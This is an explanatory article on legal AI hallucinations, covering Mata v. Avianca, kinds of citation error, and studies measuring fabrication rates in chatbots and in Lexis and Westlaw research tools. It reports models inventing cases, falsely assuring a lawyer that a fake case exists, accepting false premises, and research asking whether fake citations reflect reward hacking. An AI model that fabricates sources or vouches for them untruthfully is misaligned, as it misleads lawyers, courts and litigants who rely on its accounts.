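# Legal AI hallucination rates and fabricated case citations in courts

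## What is a legal hallucination, and what happened in Mata v. Avianca?

A legal hallucination is a statement about the law by an AI system that is false or cites a source that does not support it. The best-known kind is the fabricated citation, a reference to a court decision that does not exist or whose name and reference number belong to different cases. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, and they can write convincing references to nonexistent cases. Lawyers and people conducting their own cases have copied such references into court filings. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified more than 1,000 of these filings in *Who Checks the Citations?*, with the number growing every year.

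*Mata v. Avianca*, in the federal trial court in Manhattan, made the problem famous, though it was not quite the first such case. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public list of court decisions about such material, includes an Australian appeal from May 2023 in which a man without a lawyer cited authorities that the court called fictitious. But *Mata* left an unusually full record, with the lawyer's prompts, the chatbot's answers and sworn testimony about both.

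### The case

Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart struck his knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. He filed this lawsuit in February 2022. Avianca asked the court to dismiss it as too late, because the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel, allows two years to sue. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled," the time limit, since a bankruptcy filing freezes lawsuits against the company.

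Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had about 30 years of experience, nearly all of it in state courts. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, issued on 22 June 2023, describes how Schwartz came to use ChatGPT. His firm subscribed to Fastcase, a research service, but its account gave limited access to federal cases. Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family, and thought it was a "super search engine". He first told it to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and got a general answer without cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", all worded as if suitable decisions existed, and Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up."

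Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing under penalty of perjury. *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023), filed on 1 March, cited *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* as a federal appeals decision squarely in Mata's favor and quoted a long passage from it. LoDuca had read the document for flow and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases.

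Avianca's lawyers replied two weeks later that they could not find most of the decisions, and that the few they could find did not support the points for which Mata's side cited them. They listed seven by name. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew anything. Castel also searched and could not find several of the cases. In April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions.

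In a declaration that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* quotes at length, Schwartz said he found two of the nine cases on Fastcase, could not find a third, and asked ChatGPT for copies of the other six. It produced partial opinions with docket numbers and the names of real judges. On 25 April these were filed as attachments to an affidavit that LoDuca signed. The *Varghese* opinion begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's claim over a flight he missed because of overbooking. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", and the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided the case confirmed that the ruling was not authentic. Another of the six, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, confuses the District of Columbia with Washington State and cites itself as precedent.

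On 4 May, Castel called this "an unprecedented circumstance" in *Order to Show Cause* (2023) and told LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions, which are penalties for misconduct in a case. The lawyers did not admit that the cases came from ChatGPT until 25 May.

Castel based his ruling on both the lawyers' first mistake and what they did after it. Because he had raised the matter himself, without a motion from Avianca, the law required him to find subjective bad faith, which is more than carelessness. "Poor and sloppy research would merely have been objectively unreasonable," he wrote of Schwartz. He found bad faith because Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet, and later said that ChatGPT had "supplemented" his research when practically all of it came from ChatGPT. LoDuca's bad faith began with the March filing, which he signed without any inquiry.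 It continued when he swore to an affidavit he knew nothing about, and when he got extra time by falsely telling the court that he, rather than Schwartz, was on vacation. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the two had told the truth in March or April.

The judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a total of $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge named as the author of one of the six fake opinions, enclosing the ruling and the fake opinion. He did not order an apology, because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology". The court also dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

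### How to read a case citation

One of the nine citations appears in LoDuca's filing, slightly shortened here, as *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237, 1254 (11th Cir. 2008). It begins with the names of the parties. The reporter citation, 516 F.3d 1237, means that the case starts on page 1237 of volume 516 of the Federal Reporter, third series. The number 1254 is the pincite, the exact page said to support the point. The parentheses give the court, here the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the year.

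A citation supports a claimed holding, the legal point that the court decided, as distinct from the facts it recited or the arguments it reported. The filing cited *Zicherman* for the holding that a bankruptcy can toll the time limit under the Warsaw Convention, the Montreal Convention's predecessor. The cited page actually falls within *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*, which begins two pages earlier. The Supreme Court did decide a real *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* in 1996, but that case concerned damages after a relative's death, and the opinion does not discuss bankruptcy tolling.

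Holdings matter this much because American courts work by precedent. A court must follow the holdings of the courts above it and usually gives some weight to those of other courts. An Eleventh Circuit decision would not have bound a judge in New York, though it might well have persuaded him. Another of the invented cases, *Miller v. United Airlines*, supposedly came from the Second Circuit, whose rulings do bind him. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) argues that where law builds on a chain of earlier decisions, a tool that misstates binding law quickly loses its professional use. Fake citations can also spread. The lawyers whom Schwartz and his firm hired for the sanctions hearing accidentally listed three of the fake cases among the authorities in their own brief, then caught the error.

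### Why a model writes a reference to nothing

A language model builds its answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Its training text contains so many case citations that it learns their form very well, along with patterns within it. Castel looked up six false citations inside *Varghese*. Five lead to real cases other than the ones named, all from the stated year but only three from the stated court. The sixth leads to two brief orders from the stated court. The model had apparently learned roughly which volumes go with which years and, less reliably, with which courts. No rule determines which case starts on which page, so the model would have to memorize that.

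*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a model fresh from its first stage of training will produce errors at least about twice as often as it would confuse valid statements with invalid ones if used as a classifier. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, that confusion is unavoidable unless the training text repeats them. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Case citations seem to be the same sort of fact, and many decisions are rarely cited.

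A language model that fails to recall a reference can fill the gap with parts of real ones. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an invented academic reference that seems to blend several genuine ones. Something similar may have happened in *Mata*. The real *Zicherman* is in volume 516 of the Supreme Court's reports, and the false one is cited to volume 516 of the Federal Reporter. The citation for *In re BDC 56 LLC*, another case cited in *Varghese*, also has the correct volume number, 330, but the wrong series.

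Kalai and colleagues attribute models' tendency to invent a case, rather than say they know of none, to the way developers grade them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. They warn against blaming word-by-word prediction itself, since people also speak one word at a time. Training on human preferences may also contribute by rewarding answers that look well sourced. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes distinguishing this effect from a lack of knowledge by comparing questions whose true source is obscure with questions that have no true source. A model that merely lacks knowledge should behave much the same on both.

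Asking a model to check its own citations doesn't solve the problem when it works closed-book, meaning from its training without looking anything up, because it generates the check the same way it generated the citations. Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases.

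### Five kinds of citation error

Citation errors include more than invented cases. Liu and colleagues sort them into five kinds, drawing on filings that courts had criticized. The examples in the table come from real filings, except the pincite example, which they constructed for testing.

| Kind | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | The citation matches no real decision | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)"; there is no such case |
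| Mismatched name | The name and the reference number belong to two different real cases | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Wrong pincite | The case is right, but the page does not support the point | Page 511 in place of page 514 |
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the decision | A plaintiff quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' power "to police themselves"; the sentence he quoted is not there |
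| Misrepresented content | The case is real but does not support the claim | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* on what a defamation plaintiff must show; the opinion does not address the point |

*Mata* had at least four of the five kinds. *Varghese* never existed. *Zicherman* paired a real case name with another case's citation. The filing attributed a quotation to a real Supreme Court decision, *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, that does not contain it. It also cited *Kaiser Steel v. W.S. Ranch* for its bankruptcy argument, though that case is about something else. Of the real cases in LoDuca's filing, Castel found that only one fully supported the point it was cited for, and one more did so in part.

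The later kinds are generally harder to notice because looking up the citation doesn't reveal them. Searching a database for the reference number exposes a non-existent case or a mismatched name within minutes. To catch a misquotation, a reader has to open the decision and search for the words, and to catch misrepresented content, they have to read and understand the decision. Even then, some examples are a matter of judgment. When a second expert reviewed 40 of Liu and colleagues' examples of misrepresented content, the two reviewers agreed on 95% and considered the rest borderline.

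The order is slightly different for software. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, search tools and a set of altered legal briefs. It found every non-existent case and mismatched name, 95.2% of the misquotations and 83.2% of the misrepresentations, but only 52.8% of the wrong pincites, largely because free databases often lack the official page numbers. The exercise also turned up more than ten citation slips in the original briefs, such as "Plyer" for "Plyler". Lawyers had filed those briefs between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a small error in a citation is weak evidence that a machine wrote it.

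### What a rate counts

Counts of the false citations in *Mata* differ because they measure different things, and none of them is wrong. Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they could not find, while Castel dealt with six fake opinions. Charlotin's entry for the case lists 18 items: ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The case adds only one to his total because he counts court decisions.

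Published error rates vary for the same reason. Liu and colleagues measure the share of a model's citations that are false. They count only the first two kinds of error, so a real case cited for something it never held counts as correct, and they call the result a conservative lower bound. Dahl and colleagues instead measure answers to questions about cases, and they count any answer that conflicts with the facts as a hallucination. This includes naming the wrong judge as the author of an opinion, even though no citation is involved.

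A hallucination rate can change several-fold depending on whether it is measured per citation or per brief. If a chatbot drafts ten briefs with ten citations each, and every brief has one invented case, the error rate is 10% by citation and 100% by brief. The rate also depends on whether refusals are included. If a model declines 40 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 60 wrong, its error rate is 30% of all questions and 50% of those it answered.

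## How often do general chatbots get the law wrong, and are newer models better?

Dahl and colleagues found that GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, gave false answers to 58% of their questions about American court decisions. Liu and colleagues had eight ChatGPT models draft legal documents and found that about 25% of the citations were false for the oldest models and about 1% for the best one. The rates differ partly because Liu and colleagues included newer models and partly because they counted false citations rather than false answers. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Dahl and colleagues asked about randomly drawn decisions, whereas a model drafting a brief can cite those it is most likely to get right.

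### How the 2023 models were tested

Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 published decisions from each level of federal court: the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts, where trials take place. They balanced each sample by year, and the lower-court samples by region too, so old decisions and small states carried about as much weight as recent decisions and large states.

They then wrote 14 kinds of question. The easiest ask whether a case exists, which court decided it, what its citation is and who wrote the opinion. Harder ones ask whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below, or ask for a quotation, a case the opinion cites, or the year it was overruled. The hardest ask about the facts, the procedural history, the central legal question, the holding, and whether two decisions agree. GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 each answered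 more than 200,000 queries without access to outside sources, over 800,000 in total.

For nine of the 14 kinds, existing databases held the right answer, and the error rate is a simple average:

error rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[answer ≠ known answer]

N is the number of questions. The bracketed term is 1 when the model's answer differs from the known answer and 0 otherwise. A refusal also scores 0, because the model has not stated anything false.

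Dahl and colleagues describe refusals as rare, but they seem to have greatly lowered the measured error rates when models were asked for quotations. When the prompt contained only the question, GPT-4's error rate was 0.1% for both appeals and district court cases. When three sample questions and answers came first, it rose to 64% and 74%, respectively. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 0% to 100%. Adding samples is unlikely to have removed an ability to quote correctly, so the low rates probably reflect refusals rather than accurate quotations.

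The other five kinds of question have no answer in a database, so Dahl and colleagues used a second method on 100 cases per level. They asked each question twice, with a setting that lets the model's answers vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. Contradictory answers cannot both be true, so a contradiction proves an error. But the method misses mistakes that the model repeats, so it gives only a lower bound on the error rate. For example, GPT-4 contradicted itself on 8% of questions about what happened after a Supreme Court decision. It usually answered that the case had ended there, although many such cases go back to a lower court.

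The true error rate can be far above the bound. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the answers about holdings by hand in Westlaw. The contradiction method had marked 185 (62%) as false. They confirmed only 42 as correct, an error rate of 86%, even though the sample favored answers without contradictions.

### What the 58% is made of

On the questions with known answers, the overall error rate was 58% for GPT-4, 69% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for Llama 2. PaLM 2 came between GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and a simple average of its rates on the individual questions gives about 70%. Some accounts give the range as 69% to 88%, which appears in Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), a summary the researchers wrote before they added GPT-4.

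These averages combine very different results. The table shows some of GPT-4's error rates. The prompts included sample answers in every row except the last, where the rates are lower bounds.

| Question | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this case exist? | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
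| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| Name a case that it cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| What is its central holding? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

The perfect score in the second row is less impressive than it looks because the question included the case's citation. The U.S. Reports contain only Supreme Court decisions, so the citation revealed the court. The Federal Reporter covers 13 appeals courts and the Federal Supplement covers 94 district courts, so a model has to recall much more to answer questions about those cases.

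The first row also needs care because every case in that question was real. A model that always answered yes would score perfectly, and GPT-3.5 nearly always answered yes. Llama 2, when given sample answers, answered no for every case. Guessing at random whether a court affirmed or reversed would be wrong half the time. GPT-4 did slightly better than that for the Supreme Court and no better for the appeals courts.

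The models were much more accurate about famous Supreme Court decisions than obscure ones. Dahl and colleagues ranked decisions by citations, with a decision ranking high if many important later decisions cite it. Error rates fell as rank rose, and for every model except Llama 2 they fell sharply above the 90th percentile. The models did best on decisions from the 1950s and 1960s and worst on the oldest and newest ones. When they got the author of an opinion wrong, they tended to overuse a few names, such as Justice Joseph Story for Llama 2 and Justice John McLean for PaLM 2.

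All this makes 58% a poor estimate of how often a chatbot misleads someone in everyday use. Few people ask a chatbot who wrote an obscure opinion from 1935, and the cases they do ask about are probably better known than a random sample. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives GPT-4's rate as 43% on a different set of legal questions, from the Stanford test of legal research tools. But everyday use can also be harder than the test behind the 58% figure. Someone with a case in a district court may need local decisions, which the models knew least well, and usually wants to know what a decision held rather than who wrote it.

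### False premises and overconfidence

People also ask questions that contain mistakes. Stanford HAI gives the example "Why did Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissent in Obergefell?" Ginsburg was in the majority in that 2015 decision, which established a right to same-sex marriage. Dahl and colleagues tested such questions on 1,000 cases per court level, asking about dissents that the named judge had never written. GPT-4 accepted the false premise for 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases. When asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled decisions it never overruled, GPT-4 gave a year 53% of the time.

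GPT-3.5 accepted 34% of the false dissents, compared with 41% for GPT-4, but it accepted the false overrulings more often than GPT-4 did, at 82%. PaLM 2 accepted nearly all the false premises, while Llama 2 accepted almost none, partly because it often claimed that the case or the judge did not exist, which the scoring counted as a rejection. A model can therefore have a low error rate on trick questions even if it gets ordinary ones wrong.

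This weakness matters most for people without legal training, who are less likely to notice that their question is based on a mistake. But an experienced lawyer can miss such a mistake too, as Steven Schwartz did in *Mata*.

A chatbot can repeat the same wrong answer, so asking a question again may not reveal an error. Dahl and colleagues had four models answer each question ten more times and used the share of answers that matched the original as a measure of the model's confidence. All four models were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but its consistency was a worse guide to whether it was right than that of PaLM 2 or GPT-3.5.

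### Eight ChatGPT models on the same task

LLRX takes the ranking of the models in this test as a sign that each generation improves on the last. This is weak evidence, because the test involves three companies and only one pair of successive models. Liu and colleagues tested the question more directly by giving the same 92 prompts to eight OpenAI models released between late 2023 and late 2025.

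The researchers wrote the prompts by working backward from real court filings that contained fabricated citations. One prompt describes a woman who cannot afford the court's filing fee and lists her reasons. It asks for a formal objection, with relevant cases, to a judge's recommendation that she pay. The models produced over 8,000 citations, and the researchers looked up all of them in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions. They counted only nonexistent cases and mismatched names as false.

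Liu and colleagues tested eight models that had each been the default for free ChatGPT users at some point: two versions of GPT-3.5, four of GPT-4o, GPT-5, and GPT-5.1. The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from November 2025.

The researchers do not say whether the models could search the web. Version names such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" come from OpenAI's programming interface for developers, which suggests that the researchers queried the models there, probably without search. If so, the rates describe what the models produce from memory. People who use the ChatGPT website might get fewer false citations because it can search the web.

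### Has improvement stopped?

Liu and colleagues conclude that fabrication rates are "not consistently decreasing", and their results support this. The results give less support to the stronger claim that newer models are no better than old ones, since GPT-5.1's rate is about a quarter of GPT-3.5's.

The comparison between 1.23% and 6.57% is weaker because the researchers chose the baseline after seeing the results. Measured rates vary partly by luck, and the lowest of several is likely to be a lucky one. With roughly 1,000 citations per model, 1.23% is only about a dozen false citations, so a few more would have changed the rate noticeably. But luck probably does not explain the whole gap. Liu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001, which means that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. A strict correction for choosing among seven earlier models would raise the p-value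 to 0.007, which is still small. The reported p-value would be too low if the calculation treated citations in the same document as independent.

Another possible explanation is that newer models put more citations in each document, and may run out of cases they can cite reliably. They also cite less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did. The typical case that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 later citations, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o version. But citing less famous cases cannot easily explain why GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and still had the lowest error rates. Obscure cases are also harder for a reader to check, so a newer model's documents can take more work even when its error rate is lower.

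The result also covers only part of the market, because the experiment did not include the more expensive models available at the time or any model released in 2026. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary of the research, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson claim that rates are probably not improving for free or low-cost models. Those are the models that people without lawyers are most likely to use.

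A separate test of 21 models, LegalCiteBench, suggests that recalling a particular citation from memory remains very hard, even for models built for legal work. According to an account by Phala, a technology company, no model scored above 7 out of 100 on either of two tasks that require producing citations without looking them up. Models with these scores could still fabricate only a few percent of citations when drafting, because a draft can use cases the model remembers, while the test determines which case it must identify.

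### What the rates mean for a whole brief

A small error rate per citation can still spoil many documents. Suppose that a brief has 20 citations and that each has the same chance p of being false, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false citation is then:

1 − (1 − p)²⁰

This comes to about 22% at GPT-4o's best rate of 1.23%, about 74% at GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, and more than 99% at GPT-3.5's rate of 25%. With ten citations instead of 20, GPT-5.1's figure would drop to about 49%.

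Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A request for cases on a point that no court has decided may produce several invented cases, as it did in *Mata*, while a brief on a familiar question may have none. Clustering leaves the average number of false citations unchanged but puts them in fewer briefs. At a 6.57% error rate, a 20-citation brief contains 1.3 false citations on average, but if they always came in groups of four, only about a third of briefs would have any. The 22% and 74% figures are therefore better treated as illustrations than as forecasts, and they are probably too high.

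### When the database is incomplete

All these rates depend on telling false citations from real ones that are missing from the database. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) put 100 questions about Ukrainian law to four commercial models and checked whether the statutes they cited appeared in a database built from court decisions. With an early version of the database, containing about 467,000 citation records, 15% to 21% of the models' citations seemed to be hallucinated. Ovcharov then checked the same answers against a version built ten weeks later, with 331 million records, and the range fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%.

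The models' ranking also changed, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 dropping from first to third and Amazon's Nova Pro rising from third to first. An independent register of legislation showed that all 54 citations missing from the smaller database referred to real provisions. Only four citations were missing from the larger database. Two referred to articles numbered beyond the end of the law, one referred to a real provision that no court decision in the database had cited, and Ovcharov could not classify the last, which may have referred to a repealed provision. Even with the larger database, the differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably.

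These percentages do not carry over to American case law. Articles in a statute are numbered in order, so a wrong number will often belong to a real article, and checking that the article exists will miss the mistake. An invented case name rarely matches a real decision. Missing records are a problem for American case law too. When Liu and colleagues gathered appeals briefs from 2012 to 2021, CourtListener lacked 2,854 of the 27,949 different citations in them, or about 10%. Most of the missing ones used Westlaw or Lexis reference numbers. A researcher who relied on CourtListener alone could have concluded that lawyers before ChatGPT fabricated citations more often than GPT-5.1 does. Liu and colleagues avoided most of this error in their own experiment by also checking Westlaw.

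## How often do research tools made for lawyers hallucinate?

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports a Stanford test from the spring of 2024 in which Lexis+ AI gave false or wrongly sourced answers to 17% of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so for 33%. GPT-4, answering the same questions without looking up sources, did so for 43%. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so these are not the error rates for everyday legal work. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have since released newer products, and there seems to be no published repeat of the test on them.

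### How the tools work and what vendors promised

The tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds a search to the language model. The search often starts by turning the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings have similar numbers, so the system can find relevant text that shares few words with the question. It then puts the best matches into the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. For example, the model can copy the year of an obscure decision from a retrieved record. Vendors add further steps. LexisNexis, for instance, checks citations against Shepard's, its service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case.

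Vendors advertised RAG as a cure for hallucinations. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, said its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, said on a podcast that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) quotes the full passage, in which Dahn adds that made-up case names and statutes become rare. That narrower claim is plausible, since a model with real decisions in its prompt can cite those instead of inventing one.

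A search for similar text does not always find the law that applies. A passage can closely match the question but come from another state, from a decision that a higher court has overruled, or from the judge's summary of a losing party's argument. The model can also fail to use what the search found. If its training text mostly states a general rule and the retrieved passage states an exception, it may repeat the general rule.

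### How the Stanford test worked

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before running the test, so they could not choose questions the tools had answered badly. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned law that varies by place or time, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as the author of an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of those 22 asked for a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

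Three graders read the answers and checked the sources by hand. A fourth, working only from the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and matched the original label on 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when graders always agree, was 0.77, which is good agreement for legal material.

The graders first judged correctness, meaning whether everything in the answer was true. If it was, they judged groundedness, meaning whether the cited sources supported the main points and applied to the question. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was either incorrect or misgrounded. The study illustrates this with the question of whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

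| Answer | Source cited | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes | *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Hallucinated (misgrounded) |
| Yes | None | Incomplete (ungrounded) |
| No | Not considered | Hallucinated (incorrect) |
| The tool declines to answer | None | Incomplete (refusal) |

Under this standard, a single false statement made the whole answer count as hallucinated, even if that statement did not affect the conclusion. But an answer that left out part of what the user needed still counted as correct if everything in it was true.

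### What the test found

The study's counts for each kind of question give these shares. The last column leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, complete answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, closed-book | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

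Ask Practical Law AI, a second Thomson Reuters product, ties with Lexis+ AI in the third column only because it rarely gave a complete answer. It searches how-to guides and articles by the company's lawyers instead of court decisions. When it did answer, it was about as unreliable as GPT-4. That comparison uses only 74 answers, so its 46% rate has a margin of error of about 11 points.

With 202 questions, the margin of error is about 5 points for a rate of 17% and 6 or 7 points for a rate of 33%. Chance therefore does not explain the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw, but it could easily explain the gap between Westlaw and GPT-4 on complete answers.

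The benefit of RAG also varied with the type of question. GPT-4 did worst at recalling particular facts, hallucinating on nine of ten questions about who wrote an opinion. Westlaw hallucinated on none of those but answered nine incompletely. On 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the four factors of fair use in copyright law, GPT-4 hallucinated once, Lexis+ AI never and Westlaw nine times. The samples are small, but the results suggest that retrieval helps most with facts a model can't recall and can add errors on questions it could answer correctly without retrieval.

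The comparison may also be slightly unfair to GPT-4. The researchers instructed it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary" and to cite cases, so that its answers would resemble those of the legal tools. These instructions probably turned some refusals into errors.

### Why the tools got things wrong

Each product lists the documents it retrieved, so the researchers could compare those documents with its answer. They could not see which passages reached the model, so their list of causes is informed judgment rather than proof. One hallucination could have several causes.

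| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Legal research tools can give a wrong answer when their search retrieves the wrong case. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision by a different judge, and described it as Wilgarten's work. The order's embedding was probably close to the question's because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the short text uses the word "judge" nine times.

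Westlaw more often found a relevant case but misstated it. One question was whether a lender that receives the collateral for a fraudulently obtained loan has got back "any part" of the money. Westlaw's answer was yes, and it cited *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held the opposite. Another answer said the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the U.S. Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which a state court cannot do.

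Some of Westlaw's answers also stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. The researchers suspect that the product generated the text first and then withheld citations to decisions flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to protect users removed the citations that would have warned them the cases had been overruled.

The last row of the table is reassuring. Even GPT-4, which had often accepted false premises in the earlier study by Dahl and colleagues, hallucinated on only two of the 22 false-premise questions when a newer version was tested. The two studies used different questions, so this does not prove that the model had improved.

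### The vendors' objections

Part of the dispute is about the word "hallucination". LexisNexis promised only that its linked citations lead to real documents, and the answer about Judge Wilgarten meets that standard. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also meet it. LexisNexis repeated the claim about links in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) but said its promise was "not perfection". In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) preferred the word "errors" because people often take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication.

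The broader definition fits legal work better. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a claim with a real citation is reliable only if the source supports it in the right court and at the right date. But Dahn has a point about how people read the 33% figure for Westlaw, which would greatly overstate the share of answers with fake cases. None of the 20 examples the study prints of hallucinations by the three legal tools involves an invented case, though one involves an invented paragraph of the bankruptcy rules.

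A second objection was that the study had tested the wrong product. The first version, released in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's main research tool, because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The company told LawNext that Practical Law's tool was not intended for researching cases and statutes. The complaint was fair, though the company's own refusal had caused the problem. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access, and in late May they ran the same questions on Westlaw's tool, AI-Assisted Research. It gave accurate answers about twice as often as Practical Law's tool, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

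Thomson Reuters next objected to the questions. Dahn wrote that the company had tested AI-Assisted Research on hundreds of real research questions, each graded by two lawyers, and found it about 90% accurate. He suggested that the study had used types of question that customers rarely or never ask. The questions most likely to fit that description are those with false premises and those asking for simple facts. Leaving both out raises Westlaw's hallucination rate from 33% to 37%, and that of Lexis+ AI from 17% to 19%. The remaining 150 questions may still be harder than what customers usually ask, and the company's graders may have forgiven small errors that the Stanford graders counted. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these matters without seeing the company's questions and grades.

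Length explains part of Westlaw's result. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for errors and give a lawyer more to check. If errors occurred at a constant rate per word, Lexis+ AI's complete answers would have a hallucination rate of about 31% at Westlaw's length, up from 21%. Westlaw's rate was 44%, so on this rough assumption length accounts for a little under half of the gap.

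Magesh and colleagues say they did not try to estimate how often the tools hallucinate in everyday use. Only the vendors know what their customers ask. They designed the study to test whether RAG had solved the problem, and a rate of 17% on hard questions is enough to show that it had not.

### Newer products

LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing the first. The company's chief product officer told LawNext that the update addressed many of the problems in the study. Magesh and colleagues kept half of their questions unpublished so that a later test could use them without the risk of models having seen the answers, but later evaluations have measured other things.

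Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compares three smaller legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT on about 200 research questions supplied by law firms. In July 2025 the legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. ChatGPT could search the web, so the study does not compare RAG with a model answering from memory alone. The legal tools scored 6 points higher on average for the quality of their sources. All four products outscored a group of lawyers working without AI, partly because the lawyers wrote shorter answers that left out points the graders wanted.

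For these scores, graders gave each answer between zero and three points for accuracy, with two points for an answer that had only minor errors. An average of 80% could therefore mean that one answer in five was entirely wrong, or that three in five had a minor flaw. The scores do not support LLRX's interpretation that about one answer in five contains errors.

The Vals report also has no results for Lexis or Westlaw. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). LexisNexis had already withdrawn from Vals AI's first report, saying that a product upgrade had made the results out of date (Artificial Lawyer, *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). Letting vendors withdraw after taking the test, whatever their reasons, will tend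 to make the published scores look better than the market as a whole.

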